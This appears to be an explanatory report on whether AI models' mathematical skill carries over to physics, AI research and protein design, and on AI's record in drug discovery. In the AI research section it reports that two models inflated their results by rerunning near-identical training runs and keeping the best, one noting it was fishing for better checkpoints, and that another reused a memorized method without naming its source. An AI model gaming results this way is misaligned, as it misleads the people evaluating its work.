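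Huan and colleagues compared relative gains and found that the average gain on the four tests of other kinds of reasoning was roughly 80 percent as large as the average gain in mathematics. Without the planning test, where the score rose sixfold from 10.7, the figure would be about 15 percent. That starting score is suspiciously low. The base model had not yet learned to answer questions the way a chatbot does, so some of the improvement may just come from learning to give answers in the form the test expects.

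The researchers also looked at which words each copy had become more likely to use on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning mostly affected logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed many words unrelated to the task. This fits the idea that a way of working carries over from mathematics to other subjects.

A 14-billion-parameter model from 2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on GPT-6 Astra or Claude because the developers don't release these models for others to retrain. Some developers also now train models to do research directly, instead of relying on skill in mathematics to carry over. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to repeat published studies, with rewards based on automatically written grading criteria. If a model trained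 this way does good research, its training in mathematics may have contributed nothing.

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group, relies on this pattern when it gives each model a single score on its Capabilities Index. But scores could rise together because improving at one skill helps with another, or because each new model has had more training in every subject. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether getting better at mathematics makes a model better at other sciences.

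### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physics is the natural field to examine next, since much of the work is mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46 correctly. Without web search both scored 46, so they must have memorized a great deal of the physics literature.

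One of the problems concerns a model of a black hole in four dimensions. A published paper had already treated the five-dimensional version, so the agent had to find the paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that could solve them despite the points where they break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Another problem asks about a fluid flowing over a flat plate, and the expected solution is to simulate the Navier–Stokes equations numerically. The ability to reason and write code helps with that, unlike the proof that those equations can blow up.

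The specialists supplied the questions, and a program compared the final numbers. When the answer to a question was a formula, the organizers added specific values to turn it into a number that nobody could guess. Several more of Astra's answers were marked wrong at first, but when the specialists looked again, they found that Astra had been right each time and the errors were in their own solutions.

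*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also found strong results. Experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks for the paper and found that the best models were closer to full marks than the original, faulty grading had shown.

*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to derive published results and then work out how changing an assumption affects them, notes that a correct number doesn't guarantee a correct argument. The models' remaining failures include missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of a theory, as well as bad algebra.

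Chandra and colleagues call their own problems "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result with known techniques. Agents that calculate this well have not yet led a breakthrough in physics, they argue, because somebody first has to construct a theory, ask the right question about it, and turn that question into something a person or a machine can calculate. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that a physicist would find dull, and agents stuck on a problem are poor at replacing it with an easier one that is just as interesting. They say they can't quantify any of this.

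### A formula for gluons

In February 2026 an AI contributed something new to physics. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use a quantity called an amplitude to calculate how likely they are to interact. A gluon can spin in two ways relative to its motion. Textbook arguments suggested that, in the simplest calculations, the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon spins one way and all the rest spin the other. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), by four physicists and an OpenAI vice president, shows that these arguments fail when the particles' momenta line up in a special way.

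According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions became very long. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Similarly, simplifying the sums 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 to 1, 4 and 9 makes the pattern of squares easy to see, but the pattern still needs a proof. Another version of the model spent about 12 hours on the problem, reached the same formula and proved it.

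The formula then passed two standard tests that any such amplitude must satisfy. The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand, according to Harvard (2026). Alex Lupsasca, one of the four, who also works for OpenAI, called it "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". His co-author Andrew Strominger was less emphatic and said the team might have found "a clever trick the next day".

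Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, wrote in *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) that people had identified the problem and the special alignment worth studying, partly from earlier work by other physicists, and that the model had found the pattern. This account is fair, judging by the published record, but that record has few details. Matt von Hippel, a former physicist in this specialty, wrote in *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026) that neither the paper nor the press release answered most of his questions.

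Von Hippel later set his own challenge. He wanted a task that was out of reach because it needed too much computing rather than a new idea, since nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until somebody finds it. Physicists make amplitudes more exact by adding layers called loops, and each layer is far harder to calculate than the last. Von Hippel (2026) reports in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that Claude met the challenge within a month, in a simplified theory that specialists use as a testing ground.

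It is less clear what happens when the model looks for the questions itself. The physicist Matthew Schwartz let Claude search for problems that suited it, and together they built a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that many of these links were technically correct but not very interesting to researchers in those fields until Schwartz brought in experts to steer the work toward questions they cared about.

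### Research on AI itself

AI research ought to suit these models particularly well, because the experiments run on computers, the models write good code, and their developers have good reason to train them for it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which a model had to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch supplied a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. It then compared the result with a recent method devised by people, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. The two models in the main test had never seen that method and had no internet access.

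GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement. A generous count would make it 35 percent, but Sol's technique slowed training and seems to have been copied from earlier ideas. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If ten runs of a useless method score between 48 and 52, reporting only the 52 makes it look better than a baseline of 50. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People had to read the logs to catch this, whereas a proof checker would have rejected an equivalent trick in a proof at once.

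Newer models, released before Epoch had finished, had apparently memorized the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the best result of any model by rebuilding part of that method, without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after some experiments went poorly. Neither model matched the original, so a lack of ideas can't have been the only problem.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a more open-ended goal in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and a further budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6,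 both clear rejections.

The agents started with ideas close to the human authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times without getting an acceptance, and responded mostly by adding caveats. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

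Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Still, they complained about basic problems, such as conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and those complaints are hard to attribute to taste.

Agents do much better when somebody fixes the goal in advance. In a contest run by the company Prime Intellect, they had to train a small language model to a set accuracy in as few steps as possible, starting from 3,290. This is also AI research, but it looks much more like a mathematics problem, because the agents knew that a better method existed and a program could check after every attempt whether they were getting closer. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents beat the company's human baseline.

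### Designing proteins

Biology is further from mathematics, and a computer can't score the final answer. In August 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude could design binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. A binder can be the starting point for a drug.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports results from designing proteins to bind to 15 targets. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview worked for one or two days at a time and delivered 30 designs per target in each campaign. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured whether they bound to their targets. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 did, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets.

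On a target called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs worked, while 9 of 245 comparable entries had worked in an earlier open competition. Claude's best design bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner when the same laboratory measured both. However, Claude had an advantage over the contestants because its reading list included the competition's results.

Besides the targets, people gave Claude a prompt of about 16,000 words. A third of it covers the science, including which tools to use and how to rank designs. The rest covers how to run a long project, such as how to pace the spending and supervise other copies of Claude. Shanehsazzadeh's team revised those parts over several trial runs until Claude could keep working for two days. The budget was $10,000 for a campaign on one target and $50,000 for a campaign on 14. Within those limits, Claude chose which part of each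 target to aim at and made every later design decision.

Specialist programs drew the protein shapes. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, describes a division into three layers, in which a general model plans the work, specialist models design and predict proteins, and an automated laboratory measures them. Claude did the planning, which used to take an expert days or weeks. That saves time, but it doesn't show that Claude understands proteins better than the specialist programs do. When Claude ranked its designs, its ranking was only about as accurate as the score from those programs.

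The failures were hard to predict. None of the 90 designs worked for one target, a bacterial protein, while 72 of 90 worked for another. Yet the programs' scores for the three least successful targets were only slightly below those for some successful ones. Researchers had to make the proteins to find out which designs worked, and laboratory testing still takes weeks, as Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges.

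OpenAI has gone further by letting a model revise its experiments as the results came in. In a study with the company Red Queen Bio, published in December 2025, GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA, and scientists tested them and reported the results back to it. The procedure became 79 times as efficient. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it tried more than 36,000 recipes for making protein outside living cells and cut the cost by 40 percent. In both cases, people had chosen a number to improve, and the experiments were short.

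Finding a protein that binds to its target, or a cheaper recipe, is still a long way from producing a medicine. Specialized drug-design systems have taken some molecules as far as trials in patients.

### One model for all of it

The best argument that ability transfers is that the same models have done both mathematics and science. Claude Mythos Preview, which designed the proteins, also found the attack on the HAWK signature scheme. GPT-6 Astra answered the physics questions and translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. In the protein experiment, people wrote Claude a long set of instructions, and it installed the design software itself and worked around most of the technical failures.

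These jobs all require the model to follow a plan for hours, use unfamiliar tools, notice when something has gone wrong and try again. Reinforcement learning encourages these habits, and the study by Huan and colleagues gives some reason to think they carry over to other tasks. They are also getting stronger quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even measuring the progress is becoming harder. The failures in AI research came from models that are already out of date, so they are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

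The cases also give a reason to be less optimistic. The models did well when a person had chosen the question and there was a clear test of success, but the agent did badly when it had to decide what would count as a good answer, even in a field where all the work is done on computers. Anthropic makes a similar point about First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems in mathematics. Even in mathematics, most research consists of working out what the question is.

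No program can score a research question the way Lean checks a proof, and experts judge one another's work inconsistently. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected on a second review. A model trained on judgments like these would partly learn the preferences of the particular reviewers it happened to get.

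Judging messy evidence may be easier to train than choosing questions, because people can create messy problems whose answers they already know. In one recent test, an agent had to measure how an unknown material conducts heat, using a few experiments and a simulator that might have left out some of the physics. When the simulator was incomplete, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their normal settings. So at least two models can sometimes detect that a tool is giving misleading results. In a real laboratory, however, nobody knows the answer in advance, and things can go wrong in ways that nobody thought to include in a test.

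Results on ordinary office work also hint at how much clear goals matter. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The two best models scored 65 percent on average. Hong's follow-up (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None reached the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, although two of the six lead its Capabilities Index.

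### Transfer, or training in each field?

Whether skill at mathematics carries over to other sciences matters a great deal for predicting their progress, even if somebody who wants a new antibiotic has no reason to care whether a model learned its chemistry from algebra. If learning mathematics makes models better at everything, the proofs of 2026 are an early sign of progress in fields where nobody has yet tried very hard. If developers have to train models for each field in turn, the proofs are mostly evidence of what happens in a field where answers are easy to check.

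A company could settle much of this question by repeating the experiment of Huan and colleagues on one of its strongest models. It would train one copy on extra mathematics and another on something else, using the same amount of computing for each, then test both on chemistry and biology. If mathematical ability transfers, the first copy should improve more, and adding more mathematics should widen the gap. Companies could run this experiment now, and may well have done so already.

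Outsiders have to look for less direct signs. The best would be a model doing well in a field its developers had neglected, on questions written after its training ended. That is difficult to arrange, as Epoch found when newer models turned out to have memorized the answer. Another sign would be a model needing less help. If a future Claude could design proteins as well from a one-line request as from 16,000 words, that would be much more impressive than a slightly higher success rate with the same instructions, though training on proteins could still explain it.

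On present evidence, general habits of work seem to carry over from mathematics to other sciences, but knowledge and judgment seem to need more training in the field itself. For example, Sol and Fable 5 had extensive training in mathematics and code, but this did not make them good at inventing training methods.

If that is right, the time needed to check answers limits how fast AI can improve at other sciences. Training on 10,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each, requires 160,000 scores. A computer can produce those easily for mathematics. The two laboratories needed weeks to test 1,320 proteins, so scoring 160,000 would take about 120 batches of that size, and each test would show only whether a protein sticks to its target. Drug developers may have to wait years to learn whether a single drug helps patients.

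## Has AI shortened the path to new drugs?

By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). But companies have been using AI to look for drugs for more than a decade, and they have tested dozens of the resulting drugs in people. Early research seems to have become faster. The drugs have done unusually well in the first safety trials and about as well as other drugs in trials that tested whether they worked.

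Nearly all of these drugs came from specialized programs trained on biological and chemical data. Their record shows which parts of drug development better computation speeds up, but it can't show what the general models of late 2026 will do for medicine.

Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, divides drug development into three tasks (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). The first is to find out what drives a disease and choose a protein or process to interfere with. AI helps by searching genetic data and tissue samples for proteins that behave differently in sick people. The second is to make a molecule that acts on that target, which is where AI has made its most visible progress. The third is to show that the molecule helps patients. AI can suggest which patients and hospitals to enroll, manage the data and draft documents for regulators, but patients still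 have to take the drug and doctors still have to wait for the results.

### Why protein shapes suited AI

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. Drug designers want to know that shape because it determines where a molecule can attach. Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes from the order of the amino acids alone, often about as accurately as an experiment. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

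Shaywitz writes that AI tends to do well when there are enough relevant data, a goal precise enough to optimize, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Protein folding met all of these conditions. Biologists had been depositing measured structures in a public archive since 1971, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. A program can score a prediction by checking how far each atom is from its measured position. In a regular contest, organizers gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes other scientists had measured but not yet published.

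Evolution also provided clues about proteins' shapes. Related proteins in different species keep nearly the same shape even when many of their amino acids differ. Suppose the 20th amino acid in a chain has a positive charge and is held in place by the negative charge of the 85th, which it touches. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the protein may lose its shape unless the second reverses too. So when two positions change together across hundreds of species, they probably touch. AlphaFold learned to use patterns like this in protein sequences, which are far cheaper to read than shapes are to measure.

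There is much less data on most of the questions that decide whether a drug helps a patient. For example, no archive holds records of 170,000 attempts to stop Alzheimer's disease, with the method and result of each.

### A molecule that binds is not yet a drug

A ligand is a molecule that attaches to a protein. To work as a drug, it must also dissolve, survive the liver, reach the right tissue in a high enough dose, leave thousands of other proteins alone, and make the patient better. Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million ligands with some biological activity, but only a few thousand drugs have ever reached the market.

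Many promising ligands fail because they also block hERG, a protein that helps the heart keep its rhythm. AI can help with such problems. In *Evolving Drug Discovery*, Kazimi (2026) writes that his company, Nimbus Therapeutics, ran into a hERG problem in one of its programs. In nine days his team built a model that predicts how readily a molecule picks up an electric charge, and used it to fix the design. But hERG is one of the better understood dangers, and chemists can test for it in a dish. They have no such test for most of the ways a molecule can fail in the human body.

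The small proteins that Claude designed for Anthropic in August 2026 were also only ligands. The molecules that Isomorphic Labs designs are too, until trials show that they work as drugs. Hassabis founded Isomorphic inside Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021 to turn AlphaFold's success into medicines. Its newer software estimates how tightly a molecule will bind as well as where. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports that, in tests on structures unlike anything in the training data, the new software placed a small molecule correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. The software can also find pockets in a protein that are hidden when nothing is bound to it.

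On November 17, 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion, bringing its total to $7.7 billion. The company reported positive results from laboratory and animal research on cancer and immune diseases, but published no data. It did not name its first drug or give a date for its first trial. Investors clearly expect a lot from Isomorphic, but five years after its founding there is no clinical evidence to judge it by.

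### What happened in trials

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga of the consultancy BCG and several colleagues published the first systematic count of AI-discovered drugs in trials, *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* Looking only at companies founded around AI, they found 75 molecules that had entered trials since 2015. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* summarizes how the drugs had done by December 2023.

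| Trials | Drugs that finished | Successes | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 24 | 21 (88%) | 40–65% |
| Phase II | 10 | 4 (40%) | 30–40% |

The Phase I result is probably not due to chance. Even with only 24 drugs, a standard calculation puts the true success rate between 68 and 97 percent. For Phase II, the same calculation gives a range of 12 to 74 percent, so AI could have lowered the success rate, left it unchanged or doubled it.

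BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a more hopeful reading of these figures by the data company PitchBook, which compares the 40 percent with a current industry average of 29 percent in Phase II. But ten trials are too few to show whether AI raised the success rate. If ten ordinary drugs each had a 29 percent chance, four or more of them would succeed about a third of the time.

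AI might help in Phase I and not in Phase II because the two phases test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether people can tolerate it and how long it stays in the blood. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen protein helps people with the disease, and if it doesn't, even a perfectly designed molecule will fail.

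Even the Phase I advantage may owe less to AI than it seems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the drug researcher Andreas Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI programs work on well-studied diseases with familiar kinds of chemistry. Such drugs are less likely to cause unexpected problems, whoever designs them. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, companies also use the label "AI-discovered" loosely, for anything from a little help with one step to a whole project run by software, and much of the data comes from their own announcements.

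Jayatunga's team combined their Phase I and II success rates with the usual Phase III rate and projected that AI could double a drug's chance of getting through all three phases. Most of that gain comes from Phase I. If AI companies did well there partly because they chose safe targets, other companies can't expect to double their success rate by buying the same software.

IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials, later compared small biotech companies' AI-enabled programs with similar programs that did not use AI. Over the most recent three years, 75 percent of the AI-enabled programs succeeded in Phase I, which IQVIA calls a "tantalizing benefit". That is lower than Jayatunga's 88 percent, but the comparison is fairer because it compares small companies with each other.

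Some of the failures were prominent. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics found using AI, did not get past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* describes several others. Recursion reported that its drug REC-994 had limited efficacy. Exscientia stopped a program after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of the same type did little. BenevolentAI dismissed 30 percent of its staff after its leading drug didn't work. In these three cases the problem was efficacy rather than safety. Such failures are common, since only about 8 percent of all drugs that enter Phase I reach the market, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*.

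### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most informative case because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't stop it, and most patients die within a few years of diagnosis.

Insilico's software searched data on the genes and proteins in patients' tissue and picked out a protein called TNIK. According to a lead investigator, nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. A second program designed molecules to block it. One part of that program proposed molecules, and another tried to tell them apart from real ones, which pushed the proposals toward realistic chemistry. Reinforcement learning rewarded the proposals with the best predicted properties. Chemists made and tested the most promising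 molecules.

All this took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: from algorithmic foundations to clinical translation*. A first trial in people began in 2021.

*Redefining drug discovery* reports that the Phase IIa trial (a small, early version of Phase II) had 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Doctors gave them a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 milliliters on average, while the 17 on placebo lost 20.3. Patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity, so a gain was unexpected and welcome.

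The result was also very uncertain. With so few patients, the true average change could plausibly have been a gain of 11 to 186 milliliters on the highest dose, and between a loss of 116 and a gain of 76 on placebo, so the ranges overlap. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that develops over years.

The Phase III trial should give a much clearer answer. Doctors treated the first patient in September 2026, and about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial began, in late 2029 or 2030, if everything goes well.

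On that schedule, rentosertib will spend eight or nine years in human testing, compared with a median of 8.3 years for all drugs. AI may have saved Insilico two and a half to three and a half years at the beginning, but the trials will take about as long as usual.

### Which drug will be the first?

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, may reach the market before rentosertib. The FDA expects to decide whether to approve it in the first quarter of 2027. In two Phase III trials, about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent of those on placebo.

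Kazimi's company Nimbus discovered zasocitinib, then sold it to Takeda. Nimbus's chemists used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. But Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, would not call a molecule that dates from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug", according to AIAIAI.FYI. The drug's target, the protein TYK2, was also familiar, since Bristol Myers Squibb already sells a psoriasis pill that acts on it. Approval would be good evidence that computers can help chemists make an excellent molecule for a known target, but almost none that AI can find new targets.

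One drug has won approval for a use that AI suggested. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to search for existing medicines that might treat COVID-19, and chose baricitinib, an arthritis pill. In trials, it reduced deaths among hospital patients, and the FDA fully approved the new use in May 2022. That took a little over two years, partly because the pill had already passed its safety trials and factories were making it. The trials also produced results quickly because the pandemic filled hospitals with patients, who recovered or died within weeks.

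Most AI-derived drugs in trials before 2020 were old drugs being tested for new uses, but by 2023 only about 15 percent were. Companies have moved to designing new molecules, which could be worth a lot more but have to go through every stage of testing.

### A vaccine designed for each patient

In 2026 AI also contributed to a Phase III success with intismeran, a vaccine from Moderna and Merck that trains the immune system to attack a patient's cancer. Each patient gets a different version.

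After surgeons remove a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, a laboratory reads the tumor's DNA to find mutations that the patient's healthy cells don't have. There can be hundreds. Some change a small piece of a protein, and cells display such pieces on their surface, where immune cells can detect them. A piece that exists only in the tumor is called a neoantigen. Not every piece reaches the surface, and the molecules that hold the pieces there differ from person to person, so software predicts which mutations the patient's immune system is most likely to recognize. Moderna then makes a strand of mRNA, which gives cells temporary instructions, that codes for up to 34 neoantigens.

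The trial had 1,137 patients whose melanomas surgeons had completely removed. All of them received pembrolizumab, an existing immunotherapy. Two-thirds also received up to nine doses of the vaccine, and the rest got a placebo. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that after two years, 82.2 percent of the vaccinated patients were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0 percent of the others, which means about one recurrence or death was avoided for every eight people vaccinated.

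The vaccine made no difference in the first six months, while patients were still receiving their doses. After that it cut the risk of recurrence or death by 58 percent, according to Merck (2026). Nobody knows yet whether vaccinated patients live longer, because too few people in either group have died. Moderna's shares still fell 21 percent; an earlier, smaller trial had found a slightly larger benefit.

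*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes this as AI choosing targets for individual patients, which it distinguishes from developing whole drugs. That is fair, though it slightly understates the software's role. Experts could hardly sort through hundreds of mutations by hand for every patient while the patient waited, so a vaccine like this probably needs a program to choose its targets.

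The trial can't show how good that program is, because it didn't compare the program's targets with targets chosen in a simpler way. Moderna first tested the vaccine in people in 2017, so it took nine years to reach this result, even with a fast way to design each dose.

### More candidates, or better tests?

In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Bender, Shaywitz and colleagues ask why AI is visible everywhere in the industry except in its productivity. They call the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited".

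Earlier technologies had much the same trouble. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. In 2012 Jack Scannell, one of Bender's co-authors, and several colleagues named this trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backward, after Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Over the same decades, scientists became much better at the individual steps of drug research. DNA sequencing, for example, had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. The decline has leveled off since about 2010, but none of those advances brought a lasting boom in new medicines.

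Scannell gives several reasons for the decline. Each new drug has to compete with all the good older ones, and regulators have become more cautious. The reason that matters most for AI concerns what he calls predictive validity, which is how well a laboratory measurement predicts what will happen in patients.

Suppose a company can afford to take one drug candidate into trials, and picks the one that scores best in a laboratory test. The correlation between test scores and benefit to patients is 0.4, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it is perfect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top scorer among 100 candidates will be, on average, one standard deviation better for patients than a typical candidate. If AI lets the company test 10,000 candidates, the top scorer will be about 1.5 standard deviations better. The company could get the same improvement from the original 100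 candidates by using a test with a correlation of 0.6.

So a moderately better test helped as much as testing a hundred times as many candidates. In a more detailed model from 2016, Scannell and Jim Bosley found that raising the correlation by just 0.1 can sometimes matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. The quality of the test matters for AI too, because AI that learns from a misleading test will produce wrong answers faster.

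Bender's team also modeled equal gains in speed, cost and success at different stages, and found that a better success rate around Phase II would help most. If that rate rose from 29 to 40 percent, for example, over a third more drugs would reach Phase III from the same number of Phase II trials. Most AI work is on finding ligands, much earlier in the process. Shaywitz compares this to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

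Researchers also tend to judge their models the wrong way, according to the paper. Of two models with the same overall accuracy, one may be better at spotting the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting dangerous ones. A company that has 20 promising compounds and needs to avoid a disaster wants the second model. Bender and colleagues argue that companies should start with a decision they need to improve, find out which measurements would help, and only then train a model. That seems right, but they admit that a single company may not be able to afford it. A company can patent a new molecule, but it has a harder time making money from a better test, which its competitors may soon be using too.

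### The biology that nobody has measured

Koller agrees that AI will eventually transform medicine, but she thinks scientists don't yet understand the human body well enough for AI to find cures in existing knowledge, as some people expect. She compares drugs to keys, and says the industry has become good at making them, but often for the wrong locks.

By her figures, about a quarter of all pairings between a drug in development and its target in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled in a decade, but the number of new targets entering development each year had fallen sharply. If AI makes it even cheaper to design molecules for popular targets, one likely result is more drugs for those same targets.

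Biologists already have enormous amounts of data for an AI to study, but Koller argues that most of it covers a narrow range of biology. A dataset may describe hundreds of millions of cells, but those cells come from relatively few tissues, and researchers have interfered with them in relatively few ways. Animal data helps less than it did with protein folding. Proteins fold in much the same way in a mouse and a person, but diseases such as Alzheimer's develop quite differently, and researchers cannot ethically sample a living patient's brain every week.

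Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, goes further and argues that some of the necessary instruments don't exist. When a white blood cell chases a bacterium, a biologist can make three or four of the cell's proteins glow and watch them in real time. To measure 20,000 variables, she has to break the cell open, so she sees only a single moment and can't find out what the cell would have done next. Dario Amodei, who predicted a century of biological progress in a decade, accepts that slow experiments will hold AI back, but Plesa objects that nobody can yet run the most important ones at all.

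This is a strong argument against expecting AI to reason its way to cures, but it is incomplete, because people have found many good drugs without understanding how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Koller herself says that drug developers don't need a complete model of the body, only models of the parts they want to change. Shaywitz adds that a pattern in the data may predict which drugs will work even if nobody can explain the pattern.

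Genetics already helps somewhat in choosing drug targets. People with a natural mutation that weakens a protein are a bit like people who have taken a drug against it all their lives. If they rarely get a certain disease, the protein is a promising target. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs with such genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials as drugs without it. Finding more of these links takes a lot of careful reading, statistics and guesswork, which general AI models are getting good at. This seems their most direct way to raise the success rate in Phase II, although hospitals have to collect the genetic and medical records first.

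A drug with the right target can still fail in Phase II because too little of it reaches the tissue or because doctors test it in the wrong patients. AI might help with both problems even if Koller is right about the biology.

### How much time has AI saved so far?

The lack of approved drugs is weaker evidence against AI than it might seem. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. If a chemist had started a project then and spent the usual four years on discovery and 8.3 on trials, the drug would arrive around the end of 2033. AlphaFold 3 is three years newer, and models that can run a research project for days are newer still, so we can't use trial results from 2026 to judge how good they are.

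Primack and Rychlewski accept that drugs take a long time to develop but point out, following Bender's team, that many of AI's supporters promised to shorten that time. If the newest methods are too recent to be judged by their results, anyone who expects them to do better than the last generation needs some other reason.

The claims about early research are easier to check, but the times being compared start and end at different stages. Rentosertib's early research took 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years. Insilico itself has given 2.5 to 4 years as the usual time for traditional early research, and *AI in Drug Discovery* puts the whole period from choosing a target to starting Phase I at three to six years. If an ordinary company could have done the same work in three years, AI saved 18 months rather than about three years.

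Nobody has run the same project twice, once with AI and once without, and companies talk most about their fastest projects. A fair comparison would cover every program that a group of companies started in the same years, including those they abandoned, and measure them all to the same point.

Kazimi gives a smaller example from Nimbus, where AI agents helped his team rewrite and extend a large program for comparing the shapes of molecules in about a week. He says this work might once have taken months, which is easy to believe given how well AI now writes code. But he notes that discovery usually takes up only the first four years of the decade or more it takes to develop a drug, and he thinks choosing better molecules could be worth more than choosing them sooner.

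Fiona Marshall, who leads biomedical research at Novartis, has suggested that AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*). Kazimi says discovery takes only four years, so Marshall must be counting some later work. She doesn't think any algorithm can replace safety trials in people.

There is no sign yet that AI has shortened drug development across the industry. IQVIA found that the total time to develop a drug had recently risen to match the longest of the past decade. Most of those drugs began development before the current AI tools existed, so the figure mainly shows how long any improvement in discovery could take to produce finished drugs.

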